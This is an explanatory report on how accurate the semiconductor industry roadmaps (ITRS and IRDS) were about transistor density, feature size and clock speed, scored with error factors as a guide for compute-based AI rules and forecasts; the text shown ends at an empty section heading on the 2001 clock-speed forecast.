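# How reliable semiconductor industry roadmaps were, and what that means for AI rules and forecasts based on computing power

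## What the semiconductor roadmaps were and how their forecasts can be scored

The semiconductor roadmaps were plans in which chip makers, their suppliers, government laboratories and universities set out what chip manufacturing would, or would have to, look like over the next 15 years. The US industry published the first one after a workshop in 1992, and an international committee continued the series from 1998 to 2016 as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its tables gave yearly figures for transistor size, the number of transistors per chip, chip speed and cost. Laws on AI, export controls on chips and forecasts of AI progress all rest on assumptions about how fast computing hardware improves. The assumptions in the roadmaps are old enough to check, so they can be used to estimate how much error such rules and forecasts should allow for.

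A transistor is an electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round silicon wafer, printing the circuit patterns onto it with light in a process called lithography. Finer patterns fit more transistors on the same area of silicon, and for decades this also made each transistor cheaper and faster.

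### Moore's law, the half-pitch and the node

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one until defects ruin too many chips. At any given time, some number of components therefore gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and saw that it had roughly doubled every year. Ten more years of doubling would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He based this ten-year projection on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

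The yearly doubling more or less held. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, examined whether it could continue. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20, finer lines a factor of about 32, and circuit layouts that wasted less space the remaining factor of 100 or so. He saw no reason for the gains from chip size and line width to slow down, but layouts were close to the densest possible, and he thought they could improve by at most another factor of four. He therefore expected complexity to double every two years by the end of the decade.

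People have since used "Moore's law" for several different rates. Memory chip capacity quadrupled every three years for a long time, which is a doubling every 18 months, and the roadmap committee used that rate as Moore's law in its 2001 edition. In its 2009 edition it used a doubling every 24 months. Over a 15-year roadmap, the first rate means 1,024-fold growth and the second about 181-fold, so "staying on Moore's law" was a loose standard.

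The roadmaps used the half-pitch to measure how finely a factory could print. A chip contains rows of parallel lines, and the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the same point on the next, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, usually had the most closely spaced lines, so the industry adopted DRAM half-pitch as its measure. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or node, cut the half-pitch to about 0.7 of its previous value, which roughly halved the area of the same circuit (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) found that a new node arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and about every two years after that, until the two-year cycle ended in 2014.

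Node names such as 180 nm, 130 nm and 90 nm originally referred to the DRAM half-pitch. The names later stopped matching that measurement, partly because microprocessor makers were shrinking the transistor gate faster than the half-pitch. The ITRS committee eventually stopped using the term "technology node" in its tables, complaining of confusion in press releases. Chip makers kept the term, and a name such as "5 nm" now matches no dimension on the chip. Anyone who checks an old forecast therefore has to compare half-pitch with half-pitch, or density with density, rather than compare node names.

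### From Micro Tech 2000 to the IRDS

American chip makers began planning together in the late 1980s, when Japanese competitors were gaining on them. In 1987 the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip companies, which held the first planning workshops. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee on semiconductors gathered nearly 100 people in North Carolina for a workshop, Micro Tech 2000, to consider whether the country could have a 0.12-micron (120 nm) manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation earlier than expected. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* is an insider account, since William Spencer went on to run SEMATECH and Thomas Seidel chaired one of the working groups. By their account, the industry came to believe that it could speed up but doubted that doing so would pay.

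The advisory committee then handed the work to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US trade body, which put Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas. They described what five generations would need, up to 2007, whereas Micro Tech 2000 had aimed at a single chip for a single year. Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 edition, which looked ahead to 2010.

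The 1994 group assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years, although many experts doubted this. According to Spencer and Seidel, the group did so because nobody had agreed on an "expectation or algorithm for slowing". The participants could all name obstacles, but none had a slower curve that the others would accept, so they kept the old one. This can easily happen in any joint forecast. The smooth growth in the 1994 tables is therefore weak evidence of what the participants privately expected for 2010.

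A third US edition followed in 1997. In April 1998 the SIA invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The five associations revised the tables that year and published the first full international edition in 1999. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022), the last edition was the 2015 one, published in 2016, in which the committee shifted towards applications because it recognised that the standard silicon technology, CMOS, would reach its scaling limit within 15 years. Flamm (2021) instead counts an incomplete 2012 release as the last official one and adds that Intel and others reportedly left around then.

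The engineers' association IEEE took over in May 2016 with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which covers whole computing systems as well as chips (IEEE, *What is the IRDS?*). The newest release listed in IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* is a 2025 update.

### How an edition was made

The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) describes the method most fully. That year 839 experts volunteered, more than half of them from chip makers and most of the others from equipment suppliers and research institutes. They worked in groups by subject, such as lithography, wiring, design or testing, and each group wrote a chapter. A committee with two to four members from each region edited the full roadmap. Full editions came out in odd years, and in even years the groups only corrected and updated the tables.

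The chapters relied on a shared set of tables, the Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics, which the central committee drafted first. The tables listed headline numbers for each coming year, including half-pitch, chip size, clock speed and cost, and the working groups derived their own requirements from them. For example, the lithography group could use the half-pitch for 2007 to work out how precisely a machine would have to align one layer with the next. If the committee later moved a headline number forward by a year, the dependent rows in the chapters moved with it by default. The rows of one edition are therefore not independent forecasts. A mistake in the half-pitch row could spread to dozens of others, so ten rows that were wrong together may reflect little more than one mistake.

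The method also deliberately leaned towards optimism. The 2001 committee thought that working groups tended to grow conservative about their own subjects, and it described the overall tables as a "top-down business incentive" to balance this. The headline numbers rested partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical pace.

Colours in the tables showed how much confidence the experts had in each number. The ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) has four grades:

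- White: solutions that work in mass production exist, and companies are improving them.
- Yellow: the solution is known but still needs development.
- Interim: production can start on time with a workaround.
- Red: nobody knows a solution that would work in mass production.

People in the industry called a red cell a "red brick" and a run of them the "red brick wall". In lecture slides, the computer scientist Andrew Kahng, who chaired the design working group for the 2001 edition, also defined a red brick as anything that requires billions of dollars of research investment (Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

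The 2009 committee insisted that red numbers were only warnings, not even targets. It expected the industry to reach some of them, perhaps late, and never to reach others. Taken strictly, this would exempt a large part of every edition from checking, since the red cells in the 2001 edition mostly began within five years. But readers did use those numbers, and the committee complained in both editions about people who treated anything on the roadmap as sure to happen.

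Red cells also did not reliably mark where progress stopped. The 1999 edition placed the wall at the 100 nm generation, in 2005, and in 2001 the committee warned that the industry could hit it as early as 2003. The committee's later surveys show DRAM makers at 90 nm in 2004, still on a two-year cycle. Companies had found solutions in the meantime, which the red cells were meant to encourage. It seems fairest to score the red numbers too, and to identify which ones were red.

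### Targets and forecasts

The committee described its roadmap both as a prediction and as a statement of what the industry needed. The foreword of the 2001 edition presents it as a document that "predicts the main trends" of the industry, while the introduction frames it as a challenge to identify the capabilities the industry needs to develop to stay on Moore's law. By 2009 the committee was writing that the ITRS was "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. Kahng's slides list "Requirement" against "Prediction" as one of the tensions in the process. IEEE also uses both descriptions. It calls the IRDS "a set of predictions", but the summary of the logic and memory chapter in its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2024 Edition* (2024) refers to requirements.

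A missed number was a mistaken prediction if it was meant as a forecast, but if it was a target, companies may only have failed to reach it or decided that it was not worth the money. A hit is harder to interpret too, because sharing a target can help companies meet it. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and software from many companies at the same time, and one late part holds up the rest. The 2009 committee expected suppliers to deliver trial versions of their tools and materials two to three years before production started. A supplier that invests so early needs some assurance that everyone else is working to the same date, and the roadmap provided that date.

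Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, thinks the roadmap sped the industry up. He recounts that SEMATECH adopted a new strategy under Spencer in 1992 to cut the time between nodes from three years to two, and made the roadmap a central part of it. The 1994 edition still had a node every three years, but by his dating the 250 nm node arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace. Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary equipment and materials. The historian Christophe Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his closest associates set up the roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of that work. In his view, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Mollick (2006) treats Moore's law as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The 2009 committee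 accepted that description of the roadmap "to a certain extent", since companies had used the roadmap to measure themselves against each other.

The roadmap's effect on the industry's pace may not have been large. Flamm himself says that competition was intensifying worldwide at the time, and that faster new technology was a logical response. Intel also had its own motive. By his later figures, it was three years behind the DRAM makers in 1991 and moved to two-year steps to catch up, which it did in 1997. The 1994 edition also doesn't fit the simple version of the self-fulfilling story. If companies had just followed its table, a new node would have arrived every three years and DRAM makers would have been at 130 nm in 2004, but they were already at 90 nm. The roadmap may have worked more like a deadline that no company wanted to miss and several tried to beat. The experts kept expecting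 the slower pace to return. One of Kahng's slides shows DRAM going back to a three-year cycle after 2001, followed by the words "so we have said before".

It is probably impossible to determine how much of the industry's speed came from the roadmap, because there was no second chip industry without one to compare it with. But some of the forecasts were surely accurate partly because the industry planned around them. A forecaster whose numbers no industry has agreed to work towards should not count on doing as well.

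### Scoring a forecast

Whether a number was a target or a forecast, someone who relied on it was off by the same amount. Two figures are enough to describe that amount:

error factor = forecast value / value reached

annualised error = (forecast value / value reached)^(1/n) − 1

Here n is the number of years between the publication of the forecast and the year it was for.

In an invented example, the best chips have 25 million transistors in 2000, and a committee forecasts 800 million for 2010, a doubling every two years. The industry reaches 200 million. The error factor is 800 / 200 = 4. The annualised error is 4^(1/10) − 1, or about 15%, so the forecast pulled ahead of the actual count by about 15% a year. The same yearly error would give a factor of only about 1.5 after three years, but 8 after fifteen. Annualising therefore makes short and long forecasts comparable. Someone who has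 written a fixed number into a rule needs the error factor instead.

For quantities that the industry wants to be small, such as half-pitch or cost, the direction reverses, so a ratio below 1 means that the forecast was too optimistic. For example, a forecast of 20 nm against an actual 25 nm gives 0.8. The annualised error can also mislead when a trend breaks suddenly. If a forecast is right for five years and progress then stops, spreading the error over fifteen years understates the yearly error in the last ten. This happens with the 2001 forecast of clock speed for 2016.

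The value the industry reached in a given year is not always certain either. The roadmaps dated a technology by its first use in production, when most factories were still well behind. In 2001 this meant that two companies were making 10,000 parts a month. By 2009 the committee had dropped the volume figure and required only one company in production and a second following, typically within three months. Sources also disagree about dates. The 1994 group forecast 250 nm for 1998. Flamm says the industry got there a year early, while the committee's later surveys put first production of DRAM at that half-pitch in 1998, as forecast. When density doubles every two years, a one-year disagreement over dates changes the error factor by a factor of about 1.4. An error factor for density between roughly 0.7 and 1.4 may therefore reflect only the choice of date.

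AI forecasts and AI laws measure computing in different units from the roadmaps. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI model. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for a million seconds (about 12 days), perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Price-performance is the computing obtained per dollar, so if that run costs $1 million, its price-performance is 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Transistor density, clock speed and cost per transistor all affect these figures, but chip design also matters a great deal, so an error in a roadmap number does not produce an equal error in them.

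## Transistor density: the forecasts of 1994, 2001 and 2015

Transistor density is the number of transistors on a given area of chip. Three editions of the roadmap forecast it, or the feature sizes that determine it, for years that have now passed. The 1994 group forecast about a third of the logic density that a leading processor had in 2010. The 2001 committee was almost exactly right about half-pitch in 2010 and somewhat optimistic for 2016, but it expected transistor gates less than half as long as they turned out to be. The 2015 edition became known for forecasting that shrinking would stop paying off after 2021, which was about right for memory cells and transistor spacing but wrong for the wiring.

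### From half-pitch to density

In the later editions, the committee calculated density from the half-pitch, F, by assuming that each kind of circuit takes up a certain multiple of F².

Logic circuits consist of small blocks called logic gates, and the model's standard block has four transistors. Chan, Kahng and colleagues explain in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* how the block's area is calculated as a multiple of F². The block is three gate pitches wide and eight wiring tracks high. A gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, to the next. In the 2011 edition, a gate pitch was 3F and a track 2.5F, so the block measured 9F by 20F, or 180F². The design group adjusted this to 175F² to match real chips. Processors also carry fast on-chip memory, called cache, in which each bit is stored in a six-transistor cell measuring 6F by 10F,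 or 60F².

The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (2013) has the numbers for a worked example:

1. Leading logic chips had a half-pitch of 40 nm in 2013, so F² was 0.0016 square micrometres (µm²).
2. A new type of transistor had changed the layout by then, and the logic block took up 155F², or 0.248 µm².
3. Four transistors on 0.248 µm² make 16.1 million per mm².
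4. Designers can't fill a chip perfectly. The group added 40% to the area of the logic and another 24% for wiring channels and gaps between the large parts of the chip, which left 9.3 million per mm².

A memory cell at the same half-pitch takes up 0.096 µm², which gives 62.5 million transistors per mm² before overhead, almost four times the density of logic. A chip's average density therefore depends heavily on how much cache it has, so a forecast of logic density has to be compared with the density of logic alone.

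Because the model squares the half-pitch, a half-pitch forecast that is 20% too small makes the density forecast about 56% too high, even if every multiple is correct.

### The 1994 forecast for 2010

The 1994 table, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, has a new generation every three years:

| | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (nm) | 350 | 250 | 180 | 130 | 100 | 70 |
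| Logic transistors per cm² (millions) | 4 | 7 | 13 | 25 | 50 | 90 |
| Cache bits per cm² (millions) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 |

Logic density rises 22.5-fold in this table, doubling about every 3.3 years. Shrinking the feature size, F, from 350 nm to 70 nm would alone give a 25-fold rise, so the group evidently expected no gain from tighter logic layouts. A logic transistor takes up about 200F² in 1995 and about 230F² in 2010. The group was much more optimistic about cache, where a bit shrinks from about 400F² to about 70F².

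Real processors were much denser than 90 million logic transistors per cm². Intel's Core i7-980X, a desktop processor launched in March 2010, has 1.17 billion transistors on about 240 mm², or 490 million per cm². Its 12-megabyte cache holds roughly 100 million bits and so needs about 600 million transistors, around half the total. Chips of this generation had a half-pitch (F) of about 54 nm, according to the 2013 ITRS. At 60F² per bit, the cache cells cover about 18 mm², or about 28 mm² with the extra 60% that the 2001 model allowed for the circuits around them. The remaining 570 million transistors occupy about 210 mm², or roughly 270 million per cm².

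The error factor for logic is therefore 90 / 270, or about 0.33, and the forecast fell behind by about 6.6% a year over 16 years. If anything, this understates the error, because the 1994 row was for "packed" logic, while the 270 million includes the processor's input and output circuits and its empty space. Graphics chips run at lower clock speeds, and designers pack them more tightly. AMD's Radeon HD 5870 of 2009 has much less cache than Intel's processor, but it fits 2.15 billion transistors on 334 mm², or about 640 million per cm². The forecast was too low by a factor of seven compared with that chip.

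The cache forecast was much more accurate. The forecast was 300 million bits per cm², and the Intel chip's cache works out at about 360 million. The choice of date alone could explain this error factor of 0.84.

The industry reached finer features than the group expected, which accounts for a factor of about 1.7, or (70 / 54)², of the error. Tighter logic layouts account for the other factor of about 1.8. The area of the four-transistor block, as a multiple of F², kept falling after 1994. Kahng's slides give 320F² for 2001, and by the 2011 edition it was 175F². A perfect forecast of half-pitch would have removed only about half of the 1994 error. The other half came from an assumption, not stated in the table, that designers would not find tighter ways to lay out logic.

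### Generations every two years, forecasts every three

The features were finer because new generations arrived faster than the table showed. The half-pitch falls by 10.9% a year with a new generation every three years, and by 15.9% with one every two years. Over ten years, the faster pace doubles density five times and the slower one only 3.3 times, so a forecast based on the slower pace is too low by a factor of 3.2.

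IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) attributes the acceleration to the personal computer. Once consumers bought PCs in large numbers, they expected each new product to be faster, and microprocessor makers went from introducing a new technology every three or four years to every two. Memory makers soon followed, according to the 2013 ITRS. This fits with the planning at SEMATECH and Intel's effort to catch up with the memory makers, both of which gave companies a reason to move early.

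The committee responded by moving its dates forward and keeping its three-year spacing. Kahng's slides include the half-pitch rows of the 1999 and 2001 editions, which can be set beside the 1994 table:

| Half-pitch | Expected in 1994 | Expected in 1999 | Expected in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 70 nm | 2010 | 2008 | 2006 |

Between the 1994 and 2001 editions, the expected date for 70 nm moved four years earlier. Each edition started from the industry's current position and assumed that the three-year cycle would resume. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would join memory on that cycle after 2004.

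The assumption that the industry would return to a three-year cycle was wrong for about a decade and then became right. The half-pitch of logic chips shrank from 40 nm in 2013 to 18 nm in 2020, or one generation about every 3.1 years. The 2013 committee had predicted a three-year cycle for these chips, but allowed that the two-year cycle might continue until 2017. A forecaster who predicted a return to three years in every edition would have been right only in the last one, but anyone who gave up on the idea in 2005, after a decade of being wrong, would have forecast too fast a pace for the 2010s.

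### The 2001 forecast for 2016

The 2001 committee expected a half-pitch of 45 nm in 2010, 32 nm in 2013 and 22 nm in 2016. Logic chips were at 54 nm in 2009 and 40 nm in 2011, so they passed 45 nm in about 2010, as forecast. They then stayed at 40 nm until 2013. DRAM kept shrinking and was at 28 nm in 2013, ahead of the 32 nm forecast.

No single survey figure gives the logic half-pitch for 2016, but a steady decline from 40 nm in 2013 to 18 nm in 2020 implies about 28 nm, which the 2013 committee also expected. By this estimate, logic in 2016 was about two years behind the 2001 forecast. The error factor was 0.79, or only 1.6% a year over 15 years.

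The forecast of gate length was much less accurate. Gate length is the distance current crosses under the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor. The 2001 committee expected 32 nm in 2005, 18 nm in 2010 and 9 nm in 2016. In the 2013 tables, which a working group had aligned with surveys of real chips, the 32 nm gate came in 2009. Intel reported a gate length of about 20 nm for its 14 nm process, one of the most advanced on sale in 2016. The forecast for 2016 was about 0.45 times Intel's length, an error of about 5% a year over 15 years.

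Gates shrank more slowly than planned because a gate that is too short loses control over the silicon underneath, and current flows even when the transistor is off. A thinner insulating layer under the gate restores some control, but by the early 2000s this layer was approaching molecular dimensions and current passed through it as well. Chip makers instead improved transistors in other ways. They stretched the silicon so that charge moved through it faster, replaced the insulator with a different material, and finally raised the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, a design called the FinFET. The committee had described all three steps in 1998, and according to IEEE the industry completed them in 2003, 2007 and 2011. The committee had expected the FinFET in 2015, but companies announced production four years earlier.

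According to IEEE's account, technology names began to lose their connection to physical dimensions in the late 1990s, when processor makers were cutting gate length to about 60% with each generation instead of the usual 70%. Some companies began to name technologies by the average of the half-pitch and the gate length, which gave a smaller and more impressive number. Later some used the gate length alone. Eventually each new name was just 70% of the last one, regardless of the chip's dimensions. In the 2013 tables, the names go from "20" to "14" while the half-pitch stays at 40 nm.

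By 2020 the smallest metal pitch on a new logic chip was 36 nm, a half-pitch of 18 nm, and manufacturers sold the process as "5 nm". The half-pitch was 3.6 times the number in the name, so anyone who used the name as the half-pitch in the density model would have overestimated density by a factor of 13.

The 2001 forecast for 2016 therefore gets four different verdicts:

| Measure | Forecast for 2016 | Reached | Error factor | Industry against forecast |
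|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node name | 22 nm | 14 nm | 1.6 | far ahead |
| Logic half-pitch | 22 nm | about 28 nm | 0.79 | about two years behind |
| Gate length | 9 nm | about 20 nm | 0.45 | far behind |
| Logic transistors per mm² | 13 million | 14–16 million | 0.8–0.9 | slightly ahead |

(For the first three rows, an error factor below 1 means that the forecast was too optimistic. For density it means that the forecast was too low.)

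The density row comes from the model, not from a count on any one chip. The forecast uses the 2001 multiple of 320F² and doubles the area to allow for empty space, as the 2001 group did. The value reached uses 155F² and the same allowance, and the lower end of its range accounts for safety margins that grew after 2013. The industry missed the forecast half-pitch but still reached the forecast density, because designers needed about half as many F² for the same circuit. The two errors in the 2001 forecast cancelled out, so checking only the density would make the committee's understanding of the next 15 years look better than it was.

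Density is also the measure most relevant to rules about computing power, since it affects how much arithmetic a chip of a given size can do. The committee forecast density well over 15 years, though it may have been lucky.

### Why the multiples stopped being reliable

For the 2013 edition, the design group obtained detailed reports from Chipworks, a company that takes chips apart and measures them. Chan and colleagues found that the memory cell had stayed at about 60F² in every process from 65 nm to 20 nm, and that the logic block had fallen slowly to 155F². These results fit the model, but the density of finished products had grown by only 1.6 times per generation since 2008, not the 2 times the model predicted. Over five generations, that gap compounds to a factor of three.

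Most of the loss was in the overhead. When lines became too fine to print in one exposure, manufacturers used several, which restricted the layouts that designers could use. Smaller transistors also varied more and wore out less predictably, so designers left larger safety margins. Graphics units, memory controllers and other circuits outside the processor cores took up a growing share of the area. The 2013 group represented these effects with two overhead factors, each growing by 12% per generation. Together, they increase the area that logic needs, relative to what the cell sizes suggest, by 25% per generation.

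The half-pitch forecasts were also wrong. The 2011 edition forecast 27 nm for logic in 2013, but the 2013 edition had to revise this to 40 nm. The forecast was off by a factor of 0.68 after only two years, or 2.2 in area. The 2001 edition came closer, with a forecast of 32 nm made 12 years ahead. The 2011 forecast was worse, although forecasts made closer to the date are usually better, because it extended a trend that was about to stall and two years left no time for the trend to recover.

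The committee introduced a new factor, "design-based equivalent scaling", rather than write the slower pace into its tables. The factor stood for whatever chip designers might do to save area without smaller features, and it cut the modelled chip area by 7% every year until 2019. This kept the model's high-performance processor within the size the group had set for it and returned the modelled density to doubling every generation.

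Designers did find ways to save area, so the factor had some basis. But the group chose its size to recover the historical trend, rather than from an estimate of what designers were likely to achieve. The factor was therefore a target, and it appeared in one of the rows of the forecast that readers could most easily mistake for a measurement. The 1994 group had left out progress in layout, but by 2013 the committee was counting on better layout to make up for progress it no longer expected from lithography.

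### The 2015 forecast and the moving end of shrinking

The last ITRS edition's chapter on logic and memory, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2015 Edition More Moore* (2015), forecast that ordinary transistor scaling would become ineffective or very costly only after 2030. It set a target for each generation, every two to three years, to cut the area of a circuit by more than half. It projected that FinFETs would last until the end of 2020. After that the gate would have to surround the channel on all sides, a design called gate-all-around, and later the transistors might have to stand upright. Press reports in 2016 summarized the edition as forecasting a more abrupt change, in which shrinking transistors would stop being economical after 2021 and companies would stack them instead.

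Later publications replaced the 2021 date. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that a March 2017 white paper for the new IRDS put the end of traditional scaling at about 2024. In the 2020 edition, IEEE expected feature sizes to reach fundamental limits at a half-pitch of 7–8 nm around the end of the decade. Over about four years of publications, the expected end became later by most of a decade. The 1990s committees had repeatedly expected a slowdown too early, and their successors seem to have done the same with the end of scaling.

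The 2020 edition has the most explicit plan for what would follow:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry label (nm) | 5 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 48 | 45 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Smallest metal pitch (nm) | 36 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Layers of transistors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In this table, the wiring stops shrinking in 2028 and transistor spacing stops shrinking in 2031. Further growth in density comes from stacking transistors in two and then four layers. The industry labels still fall by the usual 30%. IEEE planned from the start to use a label such as "0.7" for chips whose smallest half-pitch would be 8 nm.

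Stacking did take over in flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, and earlier than the committee thought. Flash makers could not afford the repeated exposures that fine lines required, so they stacked their memory cells. The first products, in 2013, had 24 layers and went back to a much coarser half-pitch of 64 nm. In 2011 the committee had expected flash makers to start with fewer layers and smaller cells. By 2020 flash makers had demonstrated more than 100 layers. Logic is harder to stack because its transistors are more complicated, and stacked logic has not reached production.

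### Density in 2026

Transistors have changed as the 2015 committee expected, but later. Samsung was the first to put gate-all-around transistors into production, in 2023 according to the industry site SemiWiki. Intel's first products with them, made on its 18A process, went on sale in late 2025, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them in its N2 process, but in mid-2026 the first chip made on it, an AMD server processor, was still some months from sale. That puts the change two to five years later than the 2015 forecast, depending on the company, and the upright transistors have not appeared.

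Different parts of the chip have shrunk at very different speeds, and this matters more for density than the shape of the transistor.

Wiring has shrunk about as forecast. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, Samavedam's presentation of the plans of the Belgian research centre imec, gives a metal pitch of 20–22 nm for the 2 nm generation, which is a half-pitch of 10–11 nm. The 2020 IRDS table has 10 nm for 2025, as does the 2013 ITRS, published 12 years ahead. The 2013 ITRS also forecast the 2020 figure, 18 nm, exactly. Single processes can differ from these figures, but as a forecast of the finest wiring the industry could print, the 2013 row is among the best in the series. The 2013 committee assumed that EUV lithography would arrive in some form.

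The spacing between transistors has hardly shrunk. The 2020 IRDS table gives a gate pitch of 48 nm in 2020, 45 nm in 2022 and 42 nm in 2025. In imec's 2026 roadmap, as Tom's Hardware reported it, the gate pitch reaches 45 nm only in 2028, with the A14 generation, and 42 nm around 2030–2031, with A10. Both steps are about six years behind the 2020 plan, and imec expects the gate pitch to stay at 42 nm after that. Imec's own dates have also slipped, since an earlier version of its roadmap, which PC Gamer described, had A14 in 2027 and A10 in 2029.

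Memory cells have stopped shrinking. TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020 had a cell of 0.021 µm², and the densest memory on Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 uses a cell of the same size, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025). WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* gives the example of a hypothetical chip that takes up 56 mm² on TSMC's 5 nm process. The chip would need 44 mm² on the 3 nm process, but its memory would cover 12.6 mm² on both. Memory's share of the chip would rise from 22.5% to almost 30%, and the whole chip would become only about 1.3 times denser.

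The 2013 committee used 60F² for memory as far as 2028, and the results differ sharply before and after 2020:

| Memory cell area | 2013 forecast | Reached | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.019 µm² | 0.021 µm² | 0.90 |
| 2025 | 0.006 µm² | 0.021 µm² | 0.29 |

The half-pitch forecast was correct in both years. With a half-pitch of 18 nm, a cell of 0.021 µm² is 65F², which fits the model. With a half-pitch of 10–11 nm, the same cell is nearly 200F². The fixed multiple was a summary of what designers could do with FinFETs and the wiring of the 2000s and early 2010s, not a law. It failed in only five years, after more than a decade in which every measurement had confirmed it. The best memory block now stores a record 38.1 megabits per mm² because designers have reduced the overhead. Judging by the cell size, the circuits around the cells add only about 20–25% to the area, compared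 with 60% in the 2001 model, so there isn't much left to gain from reducing them further.

Logic falls between wiring and memory. The width of a logic block depends on the gate pitch, which has almost stopped shrinking, so designers have made the blocks shorter. The 2013 model's block was nine wiring tracks high, and imec's A14 block is 5.5 tracks (115 nm) high. The A14 block is three 45 nm gate pitches wide, so its area is 0.0155 µm², against 0.248 µm² in 2013. If A14 arrives in 2028, logic will be 16 times as dense as in 2013, a doubling every 3.75 years. The 2013 committee expected 0.009 µm² for 2028, so its forecast for logic would be too optimistic by a factor of about 1.7, or 3.6% a year. For memory, the factor would be 7 if the cell doesn't shrink by then.

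A new process now increases density less than it used to, even when its name suggests a full generation. TSMC puts the density gain from its 3 nm to its 2 nm generation at around 15% for a chip with a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits. The steps between process names have also started to get smaller. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026, By The Numbers* (2026) reports that the company added processes called A13 and A12 to its plans in 2026.

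The forecast that shrinking would stop being economical after 2021 therefore holds for memory cells, nearly holds for gate pitch, and fails for wiring and logic blocks. Estimates of AI chip speed depend on which of these limits the chip. AI processors need a lot of on-chip memory as well as arithmetic units, and designers can no longer get more of both from the same shrink.

Forecasts for the next decade depend on stacking transistors. SemiWiki expects manufacturers to start placing one transistor on top of another around 2029, which would cut the memory cell to almost half its size and help logic reach about 757 million transistors per mm² by 2034. IEEE's 2020 table puts the second layer in 2031, and imec's 2026 roadmap puts it at the 0.7 nm generation, which follows A10 by the usual naming. IEEE's 2024 edition still sets out logic and memory requirements over 15 years. Stacked logic has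 no production record to support these forecasts, whereas half-pitch had three decades of regular shrinking behind it in 2001. The errors will probably be at least as large as the past errors in half-pitch.

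## Clock speed: the 2001 forecast of 28.8 GHz by 2016

The 2001 committee's density forecast for 2016 was roughly right, but its clock speed forecast was about seven times too high. Although the committee had worked out why one source of faster clocks was running out, it assumed the other would continue for 15 years without checking how much power the resulting chips would need.

A processor's clock is an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second, and the processor's circuits finish one stage of work between ticks. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. If nothing else changes, doubling a processor's clock speed roughly doubles the work it does per second, and existing software runs faster without being rewritten.

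Kahng's slides reproduce the 2001 row for processors. Real ones reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and then stayed near 4 GHz, so the last row compares the forecast with 4 GHz:

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (GHz) | 1.68 | 3.99 | 6.74 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| Error factor against 4 GHz | – | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The forecast was almost exactly right for three years. Intel released a 3.8 GHz server processor in November 2004, but ten years later standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed (Semiconductor Engineering, *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, 2014). An early consensus estimate for the 45 nm generation was 10 GHz, but in practice it ran at 3–4 GHz (Markov, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, 2014).

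The forecast was too high by a factor of 7.2 after 15 years, an average error of about 14% a year. Markov gives a range of 1–6 GHz across manufacturers, and even against a 6 GHz chip the forecast was too high by a factor of 4.8, or 11% a year. The error did not grow evenly. Real clock speeds hardly moved after 2004, so the ratio of forecast to actual speed grew by about 18% a year, the forecast's full growth rate.

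The committee was not unusually optimistic for its time. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected 30 GHz by 2010, well over twice the roadmap's figure for that year.

### How the committee arrived at 28.8 GHz

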